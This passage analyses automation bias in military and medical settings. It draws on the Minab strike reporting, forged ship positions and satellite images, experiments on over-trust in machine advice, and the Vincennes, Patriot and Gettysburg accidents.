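Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to earlier reports relayed by The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It isn't established that the school was one of them.

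In the most specific claim about AI, Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on it, especially Maven, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If that is right, the personnel made an omission error. Relying on Maven for this would also be odd. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir denies that it is responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

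Bloomberg reported that people wrongly expected software to warn them, while CNN reported that software did warn them and they went ahead anyway. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in a different program from Maven, or if the people who saw them were not the ones who approved the strike. Better warnings would help with the problem Bloomberg described, where staff rely on software to spot old intelligence, but would do little about the one CNN described, where staff ignore the warnings they already get.

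Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that people had caused the error by failing to spot changes in satellite images and by missing public information about the school. Its sources were right about the target lists, but later reporting that an analyst had spotted the changes complicates the rest of their account. Semafor also suggested that AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake. That might be true of a detector that compares old and new images, but software that reads only the target database would identify the school as a military site, just as people did.

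The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says that Bloomberg's findings do not establish that an AI system independently chose to attack the school. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, which also reviewed the findings, says that there is no evidence Maven malfunctioned.

The evidence supports calling Minab a case of outdated records in a process that AI had sped up. No one has shown that AI chose the strike, but investigators reportedly named over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, so it is also too strong to say that AI had nothing to do with it. When a process produces targets faster than people can check them, an old mistake is more likely to get through. The unreleased report might change this assessment in either direction.

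The uncertainty about software doesn't settle who is responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In a later report that is not legally binding, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would rule it out. Software can compare thousands of records with recent images, which people had failed to do. It will help if the new tools use sources outside the target database. The Decoder mentions the idea of an automatic check against public services like Google Maps that would send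 anomalies to a person.

### Forged positions and images

The inputs in the earlier cases were false by accident, but an opponent can also forge inputs. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio so that others can avoid them, and anyone with a receiver can collect the broadcasts. The system accepts whatever the ship transmits. A crew may broadcast a false position to hide a visit to a sanctioned port, and outside interference can disrupt a ship's satellite navigation so that the ship broadcasts the wrong position without the crew knowing.

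In June 2021, ship-tracking sites showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but live webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa, about 300 km away. The webcams exposed the forgery because they did not depend on the radio broadcasts that the tracking sites use.

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, interference affected the broadcast positions of many ships around the Strait of Hormuz. The tanker *Front Eagle* appeared to be on land in Iran. Two days later, it collided with another tanker, the *Adalynn*, off the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati authorities blamed a navigational misjudgment, so the collision is not a proven result of false positions. Software can automatically reject a ship's position on land, but a false position a few kilometres away at sea is much harder to spot.

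Image generators have made it easy to fake convincing satellite images, which used to be difficult. Early in the 2026 war, the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian newspaper, posted before-and-after pictures that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Researchers concluded that the second picture was an AI-altered version of an older Google Earth image, and that the base it showed was in Bahrain. One clue was that the parked cars were in exactly the same places in both pictures.

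These forgeries misled the public more than they misled armed forces, and there appears to be no confirmed public case of one triggering a military alert. An intelligence agency with its own satellites has little reason to rely on a newspaper's picture. The risk is greater where software automatically gathers open-source material and passes it to analysts alongside secret material, as the chatbot in the Chinese ship episode reportedly did.

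A second sensor also gives less protection against forgery than against accidental errors. Sunlight that causes a false reading on a satellite is unlikely to cause one on a radar too, but an opponent might forge a ship's broadcast and also post a fake photograph of the ship. Two open sources could then agree because the same person made both. Forging a broadcast, a radar echo and the view from a patrol aircraft at the same time is much harder, so a navy that doubts a ship's reported position can send an aircraft to look.

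## Experiments on over-trust in machine advice

An independent source can expose a false finding only if someone consults it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people still check other sources after a machine has given them an answer. They usually give people a task and a machine adviser, deliberately make the adviser wrong some of the time, and count how often people follow the wrong advice.

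### Students and pilots in simulated flights

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail, since the figures match.

Eighty students worked at a screen divided into four parts. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

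Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (commission errors), even though the gauges or the map contradicted the aid each time. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions.

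The aid still raised the students' overall scores, because it was right far more often than it was wrong:

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid failed | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it. They did so on the 12 events on which the aid failed, but not on the test as a whole.

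These results also give a rough idea of how bad the aid would have to be before the students were better off without it. When the aid worked, it raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points. When it failed, it lowered the share by about 52 points. If the aid fails on a share *f* of events, then:

average change = 13 × (1 − *f*) − 52 × *f*

The gain is about 5 points at the actual failure rate of 12%, and it falls to zero at a failure rate of 20%. This assumes students would follow a worse aid just as readily, but they would probably grow warier of it.

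The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. The aid announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Students who thought the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. An analyst who agrees that chatbots make mistakes may therefore still fail to check a chatbot's output.

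Professional pilots made errors similar to those of students who took part for course credit and had little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

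Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that experienced pilots in simulated flights often remembered seeing signs that would have confirmed the machine's message, although those signs had not appeared. An analyst asked whether the manifest supported a chatbot's claim could similarly believe that it did and be wrong.

### Attention, and how much trust is too much

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, which means monitoring a machine less closely than it needs. They concluded that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A watch officer who is also answering telephones and writing up a log is in that position.

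Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. That conclusion is a little too strong, because one of Skitka's experiments found that a particular kind of training reduced commission errors, though it did not eliminate them.

In medicine, Kate Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review in 2012 of how often automation bias occurs, what affects it and what reduces it. They treated it as over-reliance on automation, but it is hard to decide how much reliance is too much. Someone who follows an adviser that is right 94% of the time will sometimes make mistakes as a result, but may still be acting sensibly if checking is slow or impossible. That does not excuse the mistakes of Skitka's students, who could check the advice against gauges that were on the same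 screen and always right.

Some studies don't separate errors caused by the machine from errors people would have made alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast-imaging residents, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the machine's wrong suggestion, but some residents might have given the same answer without it. To measure the machine's effect, researchers need to know what people would have decided on their own.

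### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simple military task. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. The experiment recorded their answers before and after advice.

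Participants first did five practice rounds with feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, participants in most rounds saw a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and they made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

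On average, participants changed their answer 23% of the time after seeing advice. Their response to AI advice varied with their score on an index of their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

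The curve is plausible, but it's weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. The effect is also small compared with other influences, since the statistical models explain at most about 2% of the variation in switching.

The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser described as thoroughly tested. Participants seem to have partly understood this, because those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

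A more useful measure in Horowitz and Kahn's appendix counts only switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of these switches were improvements for those with little background in AI, which is roughly what blind switching would produce, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at choosing when to follow it.

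Human advice was about as persuasive as AI advice. Participants switched their answers most often for a human analyst described as thoroughly tested, but when the adviser was described as still undergoing testing, they switched more often for the AI. In the Chinese ship episode, the officials planning the boarding apparently thought a colleague had written the report. Nothing in this experiment suggests that this belief would have made them trust it less.

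### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rounds seem to include some where the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately, adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. In that analysis, cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

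The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young people from the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference in either group.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons on AI may explain the cadets' better results, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. Other explanations are possible. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, so they had less need of advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public sample also came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets did. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those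 invited completed the survey.

The results are encouraging because they show that over-trust varies between groups, but a course at West Point might not produce the same improvement in intelligence analysts. The test also measured only commission errors, not whether cadets would notice an enemy aircraft that the AI had failed to flag.

### Doctors who received wrong advice from a language model

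In some ways, doctors who use chatbots resemble intelligence analysts more than people identifying aircraft do. The doctors read a case, receive a written explanation and have to decide whether the evidence supports it.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint on the trial, reports that these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

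If all of the harm came from the three cases with planted errors, the doctors' scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. So even after a 20-hour course, doctors were vulnerable to bad advice they were free to ignore. But the comparison group also had a chatbot, which gave correct advice, so the trial shows only that wrong advice is worse than right advice. It doesn't show that doctors would have done better with no advice.

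In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 doctors in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. They recorded the doctors' answers before and after advice from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. The doctors judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

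The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one of the 46 did worse with it. The dangerous cases were those where a doctor had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. In these cases, doctors kept their correct answer 23 out of 25 times when none of the citations seemed to support CORA's answer, but only 8 out of 23 times when at least one did.

An intelligence report with footnotes could have the same effect. Suppose a chatbot writes that the Jade Heron is carrying centrifuge parts and cites line 3 of the manifest. An analyst who opens the manifest and finds aluminium tube on line 3 may feel that the citation supports the claim, even though the line doesn't show what the tube is for.

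Still, the doctors had good reason to pay attention to citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated it found a supporting citation, and on 66% of the others. Apparent support was usually a reliable sign, but it sometimes failed badly. The study also has only 48 of the dangerous cases, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing but wrong citations may have been harder.

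### What makes people more likely to follow a wrong machine

Experience reduces over-trust in machine advice, though studies disagree on how much. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which falsely indicated an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

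| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: before and after the drop caused by wrong suggestions | Brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI and with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were still wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In the brain scan study, the most experienced readers apparently didn't change their ratings at all, but each group contributed only 30 readings. CNN's sources on the ship episode said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI too much. The results of the two studies fit that complaint, although they measure experience with the task rather than age or familiarity with chatbots. Horowitz and Kahn found that familiarity with AI has a different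 effect, which rises before it falls.

A machine's past accuracy also affects how closely people check it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People had regular reasons to keep checking the machine whose accuracy varied.

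A more accurate machine can be less dangerous overall even when people catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one chatbot is wrong in 10% of cases and analysts accept half of its mistakes, so it misleads them in 5% of cases. Another is wrong in 2% of cases, but analysts have stopped checking it and accept 90% of its mistakes, so it misleads them in 1.8% of cases. A commander who depends on someone catching the errors should still worry about the second chatbot as well as the first, because almost all of its mistakes get through.

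Workload and time pressure probably make over-trust worse, but the military experiments don't measure them separately. Horowitz and Kahn made the second half of their test harder by varying the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible. People switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Some of the increase may have been automation bias caused by hurry, and some may have been a sensible response to not seeing the tail. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about people doing several tasks at once is better evidence on workload.

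Explanations can make a machine's mistakes more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the loss. In another study, explanations increased doctors' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

Researchers often suspect that a language model's fluent prose makes people more likely to accept its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested it directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong claim in polished prose, in clumsy prose and as a bare label, then compare how many accepted it. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that the apparent support for a claim greatly affects whether people accept it, but CORA's answers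 didn't vary in style this way.

### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make a mistake.

Kahn and colleagues concluded that aversion was far more common than automation bias in their experiment, at about 45% for the public and 44% for the cadets. These percentages are probably misleading, because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. They say they selected rounds in which it contradicted that answer. But 702 people completing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 1,560 rounds with advice in total, and the researchers counted 1,592.

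Since the advice was right about half the time, the public should have received correct AI advice in roughly 800 easy rounds. The paper counts 718 cases of aversion, meaning rounds in which participants did not switch to follow correct advice. In many of these, they had presumably chosen the right answer already, so they had nothing to reject. Algorithm aversion may still have been common in the experiment, but the 45% figure doesn't show how common.

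Chanda and colleagues report 171 cases in which a doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. The doctor adopted CORA's answer in 110 of these and did not in the other 61. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer 17 times. Doctors rejected good advice at about the same rate as they accepted bad advice, a little over a third of the time. But because CORA was usually right, there were many more missed corrections than abandoned correct answers.

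Some of those 61 doctors may have distrusted the machine, while others may have been sure of their own answer. The remedy depends on the reason. Seeing CORA's track record might help doctors who distrust machines, but overconfident doctors might reject a colleague's advice just as firmly. The cadets and the public responded about equally to AI and human advice, which suggests that dislike of machines wasn't the main reason people kept their answers in that experiment.

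Aversion is also harder to notice afterwards than automation bias. Investigators can see the result when an officer boards a ship because of a false alert, but if an officer dismisses a correct one, the weapons may reach their destination without anyone learning that the alert was correct. Incident reports will therefore tend to make over-trust look more common, relative to under-trust, than it is.

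### Whether advice improves decisions on balance

When a machine is mostly right, its advice usually improves people's average accuracy. The students in Skitka's study gained about five points, and the doctors in Chanda's gained about 12. However, some of the doctors' gain may have come from thinking about the question twice. The study couldn't test this because it had no group that reconsidered without seeing CORA's answer.

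Randomised trials have had more mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no statistically significant improvement in doctors' performance when they had access to GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. GPT-4 did very well on the same cases by itself, so the doctors evidently did not get the full benefit of its answers.

According to *AI Consilium*, doctors in a 2025 trial made better decisions about patient care with GPT-4 but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform the model working alone. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis whether doctors saw it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors using AI again did not clearly outperform AI alone. *AI Consilium* also cites a review that found language models improve doctors' accuracy on average for several diagnostic tasks, though the size of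 the improvement varied widely and the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

The same pattern appears in Chanda and colleagues' figures, although they do not emphasise it. Their counts imply that CORA was right in about 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, while the doctors reached only 82.6% after seeing its answers. Although the paper's title focuses on false reliance, the doctors would have scored higher on this test by always copying CORA.

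That is a poor argument for removing the doctors, because the questions came from public tests with known answers, and the researchers used only those for which CORA rated the evidence it had found as sufficient. In ordinary practice, the machine doesn't receive a complete description of the case and a list of possible answers. Someone has to notice that the patient's history is wrong or that the question leaves out the real problem. Similarly, an intelligence analyst has to notice that the manifest in the database is last year's.

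Average accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. After seeing CORA's advice, doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. That is a net improvement if both kinds of change matter equally, but the advice makes things worse if each new mistake does more than about five times as much harm as each correction does good. A ratio that high is plausible for military alerts. A correct finding that sends a patrol aircraft to look at a ship has modest value, whereas a false one that sends an armed boarding party could start a fight.

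Evaluations of a military system should therefore measure which decisions change and how much harm or good each change would do, rather than whether operators score higher with the system. Most of these experiments were not designed to measure this, but the counts in Chanda and colleagues' paper show that researchers could collect the necessary data.

### From the laboratory to a watch floor

The general finding should carry over to a military watch floor. Researchers have found automation bias in students, pilots and doctors, with cockpit warnings, medical images and written advice, and it would be surprising if intelligence analysts were immune. The percentages may not carry over, because some differences between the experiments and military work would make the bias stronger on a watch floor and others would make it weaker.

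Machines in these experiments must fail often enough for researchers to measure the result. The aid failed on 12% of events in Skitka's experiment, the suggestions were wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, and half of the recommendations were wrong for one group in the Pakistani trial. An analyst whose chatbot has been right for weeks might check it less than any of these participants did. But an officer watching for rare attacks sees mostly false alerts and has good reason to become sceptical, so algorithm aversion may be the greater danger there.

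Checking the machine's advice was also unusually easy in some of the experiments. Skitka's students could look at a gauge on the same screen, and the gauge was guaranteed to be right. An analyst may have to request an intercept from another agency, wait for it and then find that it is ambiguous. This difficulty probably makes automation bias more likely, though it also makes some reliance on the machine more reasonable.

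The aircraft test took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, and their only reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. A real watch lasts hours, so officers' attention has more time to drift. But real officers know that people could die if they are wrong, and they can often ask for more time or call someone else. The officials in the ship episode had more than ten seconds to examine the report, and someone eventually found the error.

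Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. That makes the study valuable, but its participants were cadets, not yet officers, and they classified drawings of aircraft rather than assessing intelligence.

None of these experiments asked intelligence analysts to judge AI-written reports. The study by Chanda and colleagues came closest in method, since its doctors read a machine's answer, inspected its citations and made a decision. But the doctors knew that the answer came from a machine, and each question had a correct answer among the options. The officials in the ship episode apparently had neither advantage. Experiments that give one person advice directly from a machine can't measure how people respond to a mistake that a colleague has already accepted and put into a standard report.

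Researchers could test for over-trust in AI-written reports with a fairly simple experiment. They could give three groups of analysts the same folder of intercepts, manifests and company records. Two groups would also get a report with one planted error; one would be told that AI had written it, and the other that a colleague had. The third group would see only the folder. Some of the reports should instead be entirely correct, so that the researchers could also count how often analysts rejected a true finding.

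## Operators and automated systems in combat

Official investigations of combat accidents show how crews used automated systems when lives were at stake. Investigators can't change one factor at a time, as psychologists can in experiments, and they mostly study cases where something went wrong. But some of their records are detailed enough to test whether over-trust in a machine caused an accident or only seems to explain it.

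### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar, displays them to the crew and guides missiles to them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the episode, partly second by second, from the ship's data tapes.

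The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was fighting armed Iranian speedboats. Its route to Dubai led towards the ship. Aegis tracked it correctly throughout its seven-minute flight. The recorded data show it climbing steadily and sending the code that the airfield's tower had assigned. The ship received this code through IFF ("identification friend or foe"), equipment that sends a radio query to an aircraft and receives a coded reply.

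Early in the flight, however, an operator saw a reply in a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought it might have come from a military aircraft still on the ground. The operator's equipment accepted replies only from a selected distance. He had set it to the distance of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. A sailor also checked the schedule of civilian flights, but the crew did not find this one. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone change and the flight's late departure.

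As the aircraft approached, another crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up. At 15 nautical miles, Aegis showed it at about 11,400 feet and climbing, but some of the crew later remembered it at about 7,800 feet. The ship radioed repeated warnings and got no answer.

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire and spent much of that time on the gun battle. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar. By the time the aircraft was within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

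The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had a small read-out in front of him that correctly showed the aircraft climbing. He passed on reports of a descent without looking at it, because they came from people he had worked with and considered reliable. The officials who planned to board the Chinese ship seem to have made a similar mistake, trusting what they took to be a colleague's work.

Another officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, an officer judged the same aircraft to be no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

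The investigators, advised by a psychiatrist and a physiologist, raised the possibility of "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject data that doesn't fit that expectation. The crew had reason to expect an attack because intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

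Standing guidance also required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was under suspicion before anyone misread any information. General George Crist, who led Central Command, said he would have this guidance corrected.

The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, and wrote that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran and found no culpable conduct on the ship. A memorandum from the U.S. Department of Defense then ordered an administrative censure withdrawn. If Crowe was right about the mistakes, the rules explain the decision to fire better than the mistakes do, because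 almost any aircraft that flew from Iran towards the ship without answering would have been in danger.

The mistakes were harder to catch because the large screens that Rogers used showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. Crowe recommended a way to mark aircraft on these screens as ascending or descending.

*The Vicennes incident* examines another possible explanation for the altitude error, which is that someone looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis first gave the airliner track number 4474, then switched to 4131, which the Sides had assigned. A British ship then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would have seen that aircraft's data.

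The tapes give some support to the idea of a mix-up of track numbers. One operator called up track 4474, the other aircraft, for five seconds while it was flying at 448 knots. At least two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about that speed, although it was doing about 380. But Aegis dropped the other aircraft's track 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, probably before most of the reports of a descent, so a mix-up can't easily explain them all.

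Either way, Rogers would have received a more accurate picture if his officers had relied more on Aegis and less on each other, so this was not a case of over-trust in the system.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air and missile defense system. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects and shows them to the crew as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains.

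On the night of 22 March, Patriot classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Both men on board died. On 2 April, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Two Patriot missiles hit the jet and instantly killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004).

The machine was wrong both times, and people accepted its output. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to confirm the launch. The Army warned in 2002 guidance that crews would have very little time to decide once the system had classified something as a ballistic missile.

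The crews had few independent ways to check. IFF should have marked both aircraft as friendly, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the version in use performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board also found that data from other radars often did not reach the batteries, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Register reports a British finding that the Tornado's own IFF had failed and that the American crew lacked equipment that could have helped identify the aircraft.

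In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, MIT physicist Theodore Postol argued that Patriot never had a reason to fire at an aircraft because the Iraqi air force was grounded. Holding fire would be a good rule for anything the screen showed as an aircraft, but in these cases the screen showed missiles.

The number of friendly flights was a better reason for doubt. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. Even if the software misclassified only one flight in 20,500 as a missile, it would do so twice. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of them against friendly aircraft. An operator who knew these figures would have had reason to pause when the screen showed a single missile and nobody else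 had reported a launch.

Patriot crews didn't know how often the software misclassified what it tracked. Hawley, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, writes that a series of operational tests had shown this could happen. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the information did not reach operator training.

Hawley's team studied the shootdowns for Major General Michael Vane, who had complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". The team agreed that the crews had shown automation bias but traced it to decisions made years earlier. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Training was mostly rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003),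 officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

Over-trust fits these shootdowns better than it fits the Vincennes. But it isn't clear that the crews made commission errors, because they may have had little evidence that contradicted the machine's output. With IFF failing and other radars' data missing, even a more sceptical operator might have had nothing to check that output against.

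### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation.

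The crew mistook the two jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking the strike group with drones and missiles that night. The ship's system had tagged the jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian institute, notes that all the ships and aircraft involved carried a newer version of IFF and Link 16, a network for sharing positions. But Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF failed intermittently and that the people on watch did not know. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed.

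Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The crew relied on this equipment to mark friendly aircraft, so a missing mark looked like evidence of an enemy. This is a kind of over-trust involving a signal that never appeared, and it resembles an omission error.

Invented figures show why the crew needed to know about the fault. Suppose a missile never sends a friendly reply and working IFF gets one from 99% of friendly jets. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If faulty IFF gets a reply from only half of friendly jets, a missing reply is only twice as likely from a missile. The screen looks the same in both cases, but in the second a missing reply is weak evidence that a missile is approaching.

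Other information might have prevented the mistake. The jets were flying home to their carrier, but people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's crew had not taken part in planning the night's mission, and not every unit involved had received the air-defence briefing. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

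The ship fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 pm GMT. A call came over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

The investigators held the captain responsible and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved the captain of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's equipment and its lack of practice.

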